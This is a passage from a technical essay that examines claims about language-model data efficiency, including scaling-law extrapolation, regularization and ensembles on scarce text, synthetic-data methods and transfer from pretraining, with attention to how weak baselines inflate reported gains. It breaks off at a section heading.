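SoftQ has the opposite effect when the original network has much more text than it can use. For the network with a billion parameters and 1.6 trillion tokens, SoftQ puts the greatest saving at about 480-fold, compared with 47-fold for the additive formula fitted to the same runs. In SoftQ, extra text barely helps a small network that already has plenty, so a larger network can match it with far less text. But 1.6 trillion tokens is 4,000 times the largest dataset in the experiment, so the 480-fold figure indicates little beyond the direction of the effect. The fitted loss floor is also unstable. It is 0.31 for these runs, almost zero when the five runs on 400 million tokens are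 left out, and 2.44 for the runs by Kim and colleagues. Floors can differ between texts, but one that depends so heavily on five runs is a poor basis for predicting losses far outside the experiment's range.

### If the formula fails far from the data

A network with 100 trillion parameters would be about 6,000 times as large as the largest one Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit their formula. Trained on a person's 200 million tokens, it would also have half a million parameters per token, compared with at most 14 in Xu and colleagues' runs.

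The formula shows signs of failing well before that point. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because their losses were far higher than the formula predicts, up to 70 per cent above those of other models with similar compute. These runs had the least text for their size, all with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), which fits another formula to the same reconstructed results, also drops the runs with the least data because they don't yet follow a power law. Both choices are reasonable for describing ordinary training, but they remove the runs most like a huge network trained on little text.

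When text is scarce, a larger network can do worse. When Xu and colleagues made a single pass over 100 million tokens, the loss rose from 4.87 with 72 million parameters to 5.30 with 1.4 billion. With many passes and a strong penalty on large parameter values, the loss instead fell with size, from 3.62 to 3.34. The first premise of the brain-size argument, that size saves data, therefore holds for scarce text only if the developer also adapts the training.

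A formula can fit every available run equally well with different constants, and those constants can give very different predictions for larger runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard fitting procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of compute in each set, the compute needed for a given loss differed between choices of constants by a factor of between 14 and 146. They kept data and model size at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, so their test was much less extreme than letting size grow without limit while data shrink.

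Patel thinks that other constants wouldn't change the nature of his result, which is true of the fits in the table but not of the additive formula in general. If both exponents were 0.1, the greatest saving would be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000-fold, enough to cover the low end of his range for the gap with people. Kaplan and colleagues did measure exponents close to 0.1, but they used a formula that has no floor and couples size with data, and with that formula the greatest saving is 2.4-fold. No fit here supports combining exponents that small with the additive formula.

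There is probably some limit to how much data a larger network can save, whatever the right formula is. *the scaling inconsistency*, a commentary on OpenAI's scaling laws, describes a curve for the lowest loss that a model of any size can reach with D data points. The curve applies to transformers trained to predict the next token, and a brain or a different kind of network might have a lower one. Patel thinks people are on a different scaling curve altogether.

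If the formulas fail at the scale of a brain, his upper bound fails too, and so does the brain-size argument, because its third premise extrapolates from the same measurements. A much larger saving would require networks to learn differently at sizes no one has tested, and the existing runs give no reason to expect that.

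## Getting more from a fixed body of text

When text is scarce, a larger network saves data only if the developer also changes the training recipe. To measure how much such changes help, an experimenter fixes a body of text, does not limit compute, and finds the settings that give each recipe its lowest loss, including the number of passes over the text. The gain over a reference recipe is the ratio D′/D, where D is the size of the fixed text.

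### What a repeated token is worth

The simplest way to spend extra compute on a fixed text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with more than 400 networks, some trained for as many as 1,500 passes. Their largest network, with 8.7 billion parameters, had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after a single pass over 178 billion. Both runs used the same compute, so four passes over the text were nearly as good as one pass over four times as much text.

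The benefit fades with further passes. Muennighoff and colleagues describe this with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same result:

effective data = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−k/15))

U is the number of unique tokens, k is the number of repeats (one fewer than the number of passes), and 15 is a constant fitted to the experiments. According to the formula, the first repeat is worth 97 per cent as much as fresh text and the fifteenth only 38 per cent.

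| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 15.8 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Repetition therefore matters a lot when choosing a baseline. If a researcher tests a new method with four passes over the text and compares it with a baseline trained for one pass, the measured improvement includes a gain of 3.7 that anyone could get by repeating the text.

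The formula also assumes that extra passes never do harm, which is wrong for ordinary training. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained networks for 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through, and the formula greatly underestimated the final loss. They expected that suitable regularization (techniques that discourage a network from memorizing its training text) could prevent this.

### Three recipes for 200 million tokens

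Kim and colleagues tested that expectation on 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. They began with a standard recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the network. For each network size, they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the text but left weight decay at its usual setting of 0.1. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if training keeps moving it away from zero.

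The standard recipe soon stopped improving. A network of 300 million parameters overfitted after too many passes over the text, and its loss rose. Making the network ten times as large lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. The lowest loss was 3.75.

In the second recipe, Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay as well. The best value was 0.8 for a network of 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest sizes, about 30 times the usual setting. The two largest networks also did best with 8 passes, compared with 16 for the smaller ones. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the network grew, along the curve

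L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling the network roughly halves its distance from the floor of 3.43. A network of 1.4 billion parameters is already within about 0.04 of that floor, so making it still larger would gain little.

Each network size needed its own search for good settings. Kim and colleagues changed one setting at a time to a neighbouring value, for example by halving or doubling the weight decay, and stopped when no single change helped. When they reused the weight decay found for the smallest network, the loss no longer fell steadily as networks grew. Someone who skipped this search could easily conclude that large networks are useless when text is limited.

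The third recipe averages the predictions of several networks, which together are called an ensemble. The networks have the same size and settings but start from different random values and read the text in different orders. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks had a lower loss than the 3.43 that a single network of unlimited size would reach. With an unlimited number of such networks, the loss would fall to 3.34.

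An ensemble does better when its members train for longer and with weaker weight decay than is best for a single network. This change lowered the ensemble's floor from 3.34 to 3.27, even though each member overfitted more. Kim and colleagues suggest that the new settings help the members learn different things about the text. If the members also grow without limit, the floor falls to 3.17.

This result differs from that of *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, where a single wide network beat an average of several narrow ones. Repeated training on the same text may explain the difference. Networks that train on a small text many times each memorize some of its chance patterns, and averaging can cancel errors that the networks don't share.

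### From losses to data efficiency

Kim and colleagues converted these losses into ratios using the curve they had fitted to the standard recipe's results at four amounts of text. A reader can roughly reproduce the conversion with an exponent of 0.235 and a floor of 1.92, the middle of the ranges they report for their three recipes. At 200 million tokens, the standard recipe's loss is 3.75 − 1.92 = 1.83 above the floor, and the regularized recipe's limit is 3.43 − 1.92 = 1.51 above it. To match that limit, the standard recipe would need (1.83/1.51)^(1/0.235), or about 2.3 times as much text. For the ensembles, the same calculation gives (1.83/1.25)^(1/0.235), or about 5.1. The published figures are 2.29 and 5.17.

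| Recipe | Lowest loss | Gain at that loss | Gain of the best networks actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75, measured | 1 | 1 |
| Regularized | 3.43, extrapolated to unlimited size | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Ensemble | 3.17, extrapolated to unlimited size and number | 5.17 | 3.75 |

(It is a coincidence that 3.75 appears both as a loss and as a gain.)

For the standard recipe, a gain of 5.17 corresponds to about a billion tokens, which is between two of the amounts Kim and colleagues tested. The uncertain part of the estimate is therefore the loss of an infinite ensemble, not the amount of text the standard recipe would need to match it.

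Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every request. Kim and colleagues avoided this through distillation, in which a single network, the student, learns from another model's output. An ensemble of eight networks, each with 300 million parameters, had a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single network of that size. A student of the same size, trained on the original text and on text the ensemble had generated, reached 3.36. It kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement over the single network, with an eighth of the ensemble's parameters.

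The best ensemble also did 9 per cent better on average than the best network trained with the standard recipe on three tests of science questions and everyday physical reasoning. Kim and colleagues ran these tests only after they had chosen their recipes, so they couldn't have tuned the recipes to the tests.

They report a much larger gain, 17.5-fold, from training an existing model further on mathematics. They trained Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters, on another 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2. But the single model used settings from another group's earlier paper. On the 4 billion tokens, reducing the batch size from those settings raised the average from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. A properly tuned run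 on the 73 billion tokens might also have scored higher, which would make the gain smaller.

### The NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest based on the same kind of experiment. Competitors train on 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. Several tracks have time limits of up to two hours, and one allows almost unlimited compute.

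Q Labs followed the recipe of Kim and colleagues for the first entry, a network of 2.7 billion parameters trained with a weight decay of 1.6, which reached a loss of 3.402. A day later, averaging eight such networks lowered the loss to 3.264. At the launch in February 2026, the organizers announced a 2.4-fold gain in data efficiency. In March, Q Labs announced a tenfold gain, because an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

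*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reported the latest figure, 12.9, in June. Its method gets many ensemble members out of a few training runs. Every two passes, the method saves a copy of the network and then raises the learning rate sharply, which pushes the network towards a different solution before it settles again. After a warm-up period, the network also learns to imitate the predictions of the last saved copy. The method uses a small separate sample of text to set how much each copy counts in the average. The run behind the 12.9 figure used five networks, 960 passes in total and 480 saved copies.

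Mandal and colleagues express each loss as the amount of text that Nanochat, a publicly available training program, needs to reach it. Nanochat reaches a loss of 4.73 with 100 million tokens, 3.37 with 400 million and 3.05 with a billion, and they interpolate between points like these. The table shows the results of their procedure for five of the runs they report, each on 100 million tokens. They did not convert the first two.

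| Run | Loss | Text Nanochat needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one ordinary pass | 3.802 | 232 million | 2.3 |
| One network, four ordinary passes | 3.365 | 403 million | 4.0 |
| Eight separate networks, 256 passes in total | 3.048 | 997 million | 10.0 |
| New method, 256 passes in total | 3.003 | 1.20 billion | 12.0 |
| New method, 960 passes in total | 2.987 | 1.29 billion | 12.9 |

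A network without the new method's special features gets a gain of 2.3 from one pass and 4.0 from four. Much of the 12.9 therefore comes from how poorly Nanochat does with little text. Compared with four ordinary passes, the gain is about 3.2. Even that comparison favors the new method, because Mandal and colleagues didn't tune the four-pass run as carefully as Kim and colleagues tuned their standard recipe. The 12.9 is therefore not evidence that the contest has beaten the 5.17, which was measured against a much stronger baseline.

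Results in the *NanoGPT Slowrun* contest have also improved more slowly than the headline figures suggest, because those figures use different reference points. The February launch figure of 2.4 was measured against modded-nanogpt, a program built for fast training, and one reader questioned that choice in a Hacker News discussion. The June figure of 12.9 was measured against Nanochat. If both losses come from the same held-out text, the launch loss of 3.402 corresponds to a gain of 3.9 on the Nanochat curve, and the improvement between February and June was about 3.3-fold rather than the 5.4-fold obtained by dividing 12.9 by 2.4.

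Some of this improvement came from better designs and some from more compute. In the track limited to one hour on eight processors, competitors lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 by late April, with changes such as reshuffling the text before each pass and running some layers of the network several times. On the Nanochat curve, this lower loss corresponds to a rise in the gain from 3.9 to 6.1. The remaining doubling came from the unlimited track, where one April entry ran for 68 hours on 32 processors. Adding compute now helps little. In the table, increasing total passes from 256 to 960 raises the gain only from 12.0 to 12.9.

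Mandal and colleagues also report a gain of 16 on the average score in three tests. This figure is less precise than the one for loss because Nanochat's test scores rise slowly and unevenly with more text. An error of one percentage point in the average score, about the standard error on a single test, would change the 16 to 13 or 19.

### Diffusion models against ordinary ones

A badly tuned baseline can also make one type of model look better than another. An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model gets a text with a random share of its tokens hidden and predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones. Because each pass hides different tokens, the network gets new prediction problems even when a text is repeated.

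*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared how much diffusion and autoregressive models learn from repeated text, using the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. Diffusion models seemed more data-efficient when text was scarce. Both types had the usual weight decay of 0.1.

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens and networks of 257 million parameters. They then raised both models' weight decay to the value that suited the ordinary model.

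| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay lowered the ordinary model's loss by 0.46 and the diffusion model's by 0.12. With strong weight decay, the two types had similar losses at both 140 million and 664 million parameters. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage therefore came from overfitting in the ordinary model.

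The fairest reading of the table's last row is a tie, rather than evidence that ordinary models are better. The scoring method gives only an upper bound on the diffusion model's loss, so the true value could be below 3.42. Xu and colleagues also tuned the weight decay only for the ordinary model, though they partly offset this advantage by reporting the diffusion model's lowest loss during training and the ordinary model's loss at the end.

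Hiding tokens still has some value. Xu and colleagues added it to ordinary training in a technique they call masked-input regularization. The network predicts the next token twice, once from the intact text and once from a copy with some tokens hidden, and training reduces a weighted sum of the two losses. This takes extra compute during training but not when the finished model is used.

The extra gain from masking is modest. With 100 million tokens, it lowered the average loss over five runs from 3.347 to 3.317 for a network of 1.4 billion parameters, and by only 0.006 for one of 72 million. Using their SoftQ formula as the reference curve, Xu and colleagues estimate that masking at 200 million to 400 million tokens is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. This small figure is more trustworthy than many larger ones because the baseline already had carefully tuned weight decay.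 Masking also lowered the loss on computer code at all five network sizes, although the team had tuned the masking settings only on ordinary text.

Masking probably helps by making memorization less useful. A network can learn that a rare name preceded a particular phrase in its training text, but this doesn't help with new text. If training sometimes hides the name, the network has to rely on more general clues. The results fit this explanation, since many of the largest improvements came on common words and punctuation marks that followed something unusual, such as a rare name or a broken piece of a word.

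### Do the gains persist with more text?

The gains from strong weight decay and ensembles in pretraining were measured on at most 1.6 billion tokens, so any estimate of their value for the largest models is an extrapolation. Q Labs calls the scaling behaviour of the contest's techniques "an open empirical question".

Kim and colleagues expect a constant gain because their three curves nearly share an exponent and a floor. For two curves of the form L = E + A/Dᵅ with the same E and α, that constant is

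D′/D = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α)

With α = 0.235, lowering A by 32 per cent is enough for a gain of 5.17.

Small differences between the curves could change this a lot. The next table starts from a gain of about 5 at 200 million tokens and extends the curves to larger datasets, using the two ends of the fitted ranges (0.23 and 0.24 for the exponent, 1.89 and 1.96 for the floor).

| Assumption | Gain at 20 billion tokens | Gain at 20 trillion tokens |
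|---|---|---|
| Same exponent and same floor | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| New recipe has the higher exponent | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| New recipe has the lower exponent | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| New recipe has the lower floor | 8.8 | about 5,900 |
| New recipe has the higher floor | 3.2 | 0.4 |

The exponents hardly matter, but at 20 trillion tokens the comparison depends almost entirely on the loss floors. If the new recipe's floor is only 0.07 higher, the old recipe eventually becomes more data-efficient. The fits can't rule this out because all the measured losses are far above the floor.

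Two theoretical arguments suggest that different recipes share the same floor and exponent. Kim and colleagues argue that if every recipe would find the best possible predictor given unlimited text and compute, each one's floor is the unpredictability of language itself. A 2026 theory derives the exponent from the statistics of language alone. If that is right, better training methods can lower the constant A but can't make the loss fall faster with more text. Both arguments assume that training makes good use of the text, which may not be true of the standard recipe because it overfits.

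The constant gain also applies only to the best loss that each recipe can reach with networks of any size. If a network of fixed size were trained on more and more text, the benefit of strong weight decay would probably shrink. Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay falls as the amount of text grows, and stays near 0.8 only if the network grows in proportion. In their mathematics experiment, with 4 billion new tokens available to train a network of 3 billion parameters, extra weight decay didn't help, although the ensemble did.

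## Counting text that models generate from their own training data

A developer with a fixed body of text can train a model on it, have that model write more text, and train another model on both. The generated text can't contain true facts about the world that the generator didn't get from the original, except by luck. It can still help, because ordinary training leaves some of the information in the original unused. For example, *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) points out that networks trained on "A is B" can't generalize to "B is A". A model given "A is B" in its prompt can write the reversed version, and another network can then learn it through training. A learner that had already drawn every conclusion the original supports would gain nothing from the generated text.

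If a model learned only from the fixed text, the text it generates adds to the tokens processed, and therefore to compute, but not to D. If it learned from anything else, its output can contain outside knowledge and counts as new data. The text that Kim and colleagues' ensemble generated for its student adds nothing to D, because the ensemble had seen only the same 200 million tokens. Imagined play, in which a game-playing program practises in a simulation it learned from its own games, also adds nothing to D.

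### Writing one document from another

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it makes poor use of the connections between documents. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* describes a way to learn from those connections:

1. Find pairs of similar documents in the fixed text. A separate model turns each document into a list of 1,024 numbers, and the procedure keeps pairs whose lists are close. It drops pairs that share a run of 13 tokens, which discourages copying.
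2. Take a network already pretrained on the fixed text and train it further to write one document of each pair from the other.
3. Give this generator documents drawn at random from the fixed text, and train a new network on its output mixed with the originals.

From a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego, the generator wrote an essay on espresso machines and an article comparing the city's coffee with New York's. The researchers explain the benefit by supposing that similar documents d₁ and d₂ express a shared concept c:

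P(d₂ | d₁) = sum over all c of P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁)

In an idealized account, the generator has to infer the concept from the first document to write the second, and ordinary pretraining never requires this inference. The evidence for this account is that another language model, when asked, could name a plausible shared concept for each pair.

The main experiments used networks of 3 billion parameters and six question-answering tests.

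| Tokens processed | Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 10 billion real tokens, 20 passes | 47.7% |
| 200 billion | 10 billion real tokens, 12.5 passes, plus 75 billion generated | 50.0% |
| 200 billion | 200 billion real tokens, one pass | 53.2% |
| 1 trillion | 50 billion real tokens, 20 passes | 55.4% |
| 1 trillion | 50 billion real tokens, 17.5 passes, plus 125 billion generated | 56.2% |
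| 1 trillion | 482 billion real tokens, about two passes | 57.1% |

In the shorter runs, generated text produced 42 per cent of the improvement that came from 20 times as much real text. In the longer runs it produced 48 per cent, but the comparison model had only about ten times as much real text, because the team had no more. The abstract's figure of "up to 60%" comes from a larger network. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a thesis that includes this work, reports a gain of 1.32 points out of a possible 2.26, or 58 per cent, for a network with 6 billion parameters.

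These percentages are ratios of small differences. The team also compared two models that should be almost equal, one trained on 400 billion tokens in a single pass and the other on 200 billion tokens in two passes. Their average scores agreed, but their scores on single tests differed by up to five points. The average gain of 0.84 points over six such tests in the longer runs could easily be due to chance.

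The loss on new text is less noisy, and by that measure the method looks weaker at the larger scale. On a collection of web text, generated documents reduced the loss about half as much as extra real text did in the shorter runs, but only about a sixth as much in the longer ones.

### From a share of the gain to a ratio of data

If accuracy rises with the logarithm of effective data, a method that recovers 42 per cent of the gain from 20 times the data is about 1.7 times as data-efficient as the baseline here (D′/D), not 8.4 times. The baseline had already made 20 passes over its 10 billion tokens, equivalent to about 118 billion fresh tokens under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. The comparison model had 200 billion fresh tokens, and 42 per cent of the way from 118 to 200 billion on a logarithmic scale is about 147 billion. To get that much effective data from a run of 200 billion tokens,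 the baseline would need about 17 billion unique tokens instead of 10 billion.

The estimate depends on how much the repeats were worth. If they were worth nothing, the same calculation would give 20^0.42, or about 3.5. The true figure is probably between 1.7 and 3.5, and closer to 1.7, because 20 passes are certainly worth more than one. The team also used the same learning-rate schedule and batch size throughout, so retuning them for the baseline might have narrowed the gap further.

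The gain also takes more compute than the table shows, because the 200 billion tokens cover only the final training run. The generator starts from a finished baseline model, so a developer must also complete an earlier full run and use compute to generate the text.

The method also breaks the counting rule in one place, because the model that finds similar documents, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, was trained on text outside the fixed collection. The researchers regard its role as minor, since it only has to separate related documents from unrelated ones. But the relationships between documents are a large part of what the method is supposed to extract from the fixed text. An outside model might match a research paper with code that describes the same idea when a model trained on 10 billion tokens would not. The researchers suggest using the pretrained network's internal activity to find the pairs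 instead. Until somebody tries this at full scale, the measured gain is best treated as an upper limit on what the fixed text alone can provide.

Generated text also contains mistakes. An automated check found factual errors in 2 per cent of real documents, 9 per cent of documents generated from 50 billion real tokens and 15 per cent of those generated from 10 billion. These errors may partly explain why more generated text didn't always help. In the longer runs with 3 billion parameters, 125 billion generated tokens gave better results than 250 billion on all but one measure.

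### Artificial patterns

A developer can also generate training data without using any text. The experiment on artificial patterns cited in the LessWrong post comes from *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026). A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a single rule. The grids in this experiment had 12 × 12 cells, each in one of ten states. The rule was a small neural network with random parameters, which set each cell's next state from the 3 × 3 block around it.

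Every sequence of grids followed a different rule, so a language model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. Lee and colleagues think working out these rules teaches the model a general skill that also helps with text. To exclude patterns that were too simple, they kept only sequences that a standard compression program couldn't shrink to less than half their size.

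They trained networks on 164 million tokens of these patterns and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. In networks with 1.6 billion and 3 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity by 4 to 6 per cent. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a reduction of 5 per cent means a loss about 0.05 lower. Lee and colleagues also measured learning speed:

speed-up = tokens the baseline needs / (pattern tokens + text tokens the new method needs)

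Both counts stop at the baseline's final loss. The speed-up was between 1.3 and 1.6. At 1.6, a network would match a baseline trained on 98 billion tokens after about 61 billion. Since no text was repeated, the speed-up is also roughly the gain in data efficiency. The patterns don't count towards D, because the random networks that produced them had not been trained on any data.

### When the baseline gets the same compute

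*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* casts doubt on this gain. The researchers repeated one of the experiments, with a 400-million-parameter network and about 9 billion tokens of text, and found that patterns lowered perplexity by 5.4 per cent. They then reduced the spread of the random starting values in the token embeddings. This change alone improved the baseline by 9.0 per cent, and the patterns no longer made a measurable difference. The researchers didn't search again for the best number of pattern tokens, so this result mainly shows that the original baseline was weak.

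Lee and colleagues also found that 164 million tokens of patterns prepared a network better than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Their control may partly explain this result. They treated the preparatory text as a separate phase with its own learning-rate schedule, and then restarted the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* found that restarting the optimizer between two phases of ordinary text raised the final loss.

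The researchers next fixed the total compute and varied the share spent on patterns. In the test with scarce text, each run had 10¹⁸ operations and 100 million unique tokens, and the researchers searched for the best network size for each method and share. Spending 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the compute on patterns always gave a higher loss than spending all of it on text. Patterns also gave no significant improvement when text was plentiful, including in a run with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens.

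However, the scarce-text test involved little repetition. The best networks had between 561 million and 708 million parameters, and at that size 10¹⁸ operations are enough for only two or three passes over 100 million tokens. Repeated text is still nearly as good as fresh text at that point, so patterns were compared with a much stronger alternative than they would have been after 16 passes.

Adding patterns to a fixed amount of training on text helped at 50 million and 100 million tokens, even with good starting values, but not at a billion. The smaller amounts are in the range of what people hear while growing up, so the result matters for the comparison with human learners. But the baseline didn't get the extra compute, and the scarce-text test suggests that using it for a second or third pass over the text would have helped more. Nobody has tested whether patterns add anything to a recipe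 with many passes and strong weight decay, so the 1.6-fold speed-up shouldn't yet count as an established gain in data efficiency.

Networks also lose what they learn from the patterns. In the researchers' tests, models began to predict the patterns less well as soon as training on ordinary text started. Mixing patterns into every batch prevented this decline but didn't significantly improve the prediction of ordinary text.

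### Rewriting by a stronger model

Developers generate most synthetic training text differently, by having an existing language model rewrite web pages or answer questions about them. *WRAP++* (2026) traces this practice to a 2024 method that turned noisy web text into questions and answers. Later projects applied it on a much larger scale. The Nemotron-CC dataset contains about 2 trillion generated tokens, and synthetic data made up 40 per cent of the pretraining data for Microsoft's Phi-4 model.

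A strong rewriter, or teacher, can correct an error, explain a term or add a missing step because it was trained on other text about the subject. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* notes that models trained only on a teacher's text often learn very efficiently but eventually level off at the teacher's ability. The paper's own generator had no such outside knowledge, and its output worked best when mixed with real text.

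Yang's thesis contains examples of both kinds. In an earlier chapter, Yang used GPT-4 to expand collections of about a million tokens to as many as 455 million. A model trained on the expanded text got steadily better at answering questions about the collection, while simple paraphrases helped little. After also testing a weaker generator, Yang concluded that the text taught facts from the collection and didn't just pass on GPT-4's abilities. But GPT-4 had learned from vast amounts of other text how to explain and connect those facts. Yang ruled out stronger teachers in the later work on pretraining, because they would make improvement trivial to achieve.

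The thesis also describes a model whose score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent after training on just 1,000 worked solutions. Google's Gemini wrote the solutions, so the figure of 1,000 leaves out the data Gemini learned from.

An invented example shows how much the count can change. Suppose a developer adds 75 billion generated tokens to 10 billion tokens of real text, and the resulting model matches what the standard recipe achieves with 20 billion real tokens. The generator could have learned only from the same 10 billion real tokens, or it could be a teacher that learned from 15 trillion tokens, including those 10 billion.

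| What D includes | D′/D with own generator | D′/D with outside teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 20/10 = 2 | 20/10 = 2 |
| Original text and the teacher's output | 2 (no teacher) | 20/85 = 0.24 |
| All text that any model in the process learned from | 2 | 20/15,000 = 0.0013 |

The gain is twofold under every way of counting when the developer uses its own generator. The first row gives the same gain for the outside teacher, but only because it leaves the teacher out of the count.

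The last row shows that the original text clearly wouldn't have been enough to produce the model. But it exaggerates how much data reached the new model, since 75 billion tokens can't pass on everything a teacher learned from 15 trillion. The middle row counts only the text the new model was trained on, just as estimates for people include the books a person reads but not everything the books' authors had read. A measurement of a training method should use the last row, because the method can't work without the teacher's text. If the teacher's developer hasn't published how much text that was, nobody can calculate the ratio, and the twofold figure in the first row is no substitute.

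## Valuing pretraining as extra data for a new task

Developers usually build a network for a narrow task by pretraining it on a large body of general text and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the task. A developer who already has a pretrained network mainly wants to know how many fewer examples of the new task it will need.

### Effective data transferred

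Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this saving for computer code in the Python language:

1. They trained networks of many sizes from scratch on different amounts of Python, and stopped each run when its loss on new code was lowest.
2. They pretrained networks of the same sizes on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles, and fine-tuned them on Python.
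3. For each fine-tuned network, they worked out how much Python a fresh network of the same size would need to reach the same loss. They then subtracted the Python used for fine-tuning.

The effective data transferred, D_T, is the extra data a network trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained network fine-tuned on the new task. If a pretrained network fine-tuned on 1 million characters of Python does as well as one trained from scratch on 251 million, D_T is 250 million characters.

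When Python was scarce, a short formula described the results well:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of data for the new task, and N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38, with data measured in characters. These exponents are unrelated to the α and β in the loss formulas. Data is "scarce" when there is at most a tenth of the Python that a network of that size would need to get within 1 per cent of its best possible loss.

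The exponent β describes the effect of network size. With text pretraining, β is 0.38, so a network ten times as large gets 10^0.38, or about 2.4, times as much effective data from the same pretraining text. When Hernandez and colleagues pretrained networks on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, β was again 0.38. They infer that β depends on the type of network and the new task, but not on the pretraining data.

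The exponent α describes how D_T grows with the amount of data for the new task. If α were 0, pretraining would be worth a fixed number of examples, as Tucker and colleagues assume in their model. If α were 1, pretraining would multiply the value of every example by a constant. The measured value of 0.18 is much closer to the first case, so doubling the amount of Python data raises D_T by only 13 per cent. When the pretraining data included other programming languages, α fell to 0.096, and the researchers interpret a low α as a sign that the pretraining data is similar to the data for the new task. The evidence for that interpretation is thin because it comes from only two pretraining mixes and one new task.

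### From one million characters to a hundred million

Take a network of 100 million parameters and 1 million characters of Python.

- N^0.38 = (10⁸)^0.38 = 1,096
- D_F^0.18 = (10⁶)^0.18 = 12.0
- D_T = 19,000 × 12.0 × 1,096 = 250 million characters

The multiplier is (D_F + D_T)/D_F, or 251. The pretrained network performs as if it had 251 times as much Python.

With 100 times as much Python, D_F^0.18 rises to 27.5 and D_T to 574 million characters. Pretraining is worth 2.3 times as much Python as before, but the developer already has 100 times as much, so the multiplier falls to 6.7. The table also covers a larger network and the pretraining mix that is half code.

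| Parameters | Python for fine-tuning (characters) | D_T from text | Multiplier from text | Multiplier from text and other code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million | 250 million | 251 | 868 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 574 million | 6.7 | 14.5 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 601 million | 602 | 2,082 |
| 1 billion | 100 million | 1.38 billion | 14.8 | 33.4 |

These figures are approximate. For a 40-million-parameter network fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of D_T to D_F of about 1,000 off their measured curves, while their fitted formula gives about 475.

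The multipliers also leave out the pretraining text. In the first row, 24 billion characters of text replaced 250 million characters of Python, so each character of text was worth about a hundredth of a character of code. Counting all the data, the pretrained network needed almost 100 times as much as the one trained from scratch. Pretraining saves data overall only if many tasks share it. If each task gained as much as this one, it would take about 96 to offset the text.

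### Tuning on both sides of the comparison

The multiplier depends on how well the experimenter trained the fresh networks. Hernandez and colleagues used settings chosen for training from scratch on ordinary text, and on their smallest datasets training ended before the learning rate finished its initial rise. In the first row of the table, the fresh network would have less than one token of Python per parameter. Kim and colleagues found that strong weight decay helps a lot when data are that scarce. A well-tuned fresh network would therefore probably need fewer than 251 million characters, which would lower the multiplier.

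An experimenter who tests only the usual method of fine-tuning will undervalue pretraining. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* describes experiments with 150-million-parameter networks and 4 million tokens of data for the new task. Developers usually lower the learning rate almost to zero during pretraining, then reset the optimizer and start a new schedule for fine-tuning. The researchers instead used a single schedule and placed the task data at the end, where the learning rate falls sharply. To match the result, the usual method would have needed 2.8 times as much task data for instruction following, 6.4 times as much for mathematics and 9.9 times as much for code. Even with the usual schedule, mixing some general text into the fine-tuning data raised data efficiency by a factor of up to 1.87.

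Some of the apparent transfer from text could also come from Python already in the pretraining data. Without fine-tuning, the larger networks predicted Python about as well as networks trained from scratch on an amount of code equal to 0.3 per cent of the pretraining text. Hernandez and colleagues reasoned that if the text already contained that much Python, adding the same amount again would double the effective data. The effective data instead rose 4.5-fold, so they concluded that most of the measured transfer came from text rather than code. A smaller amount of Python in the pretraining data could still have contributed.

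### When pretraining hurts

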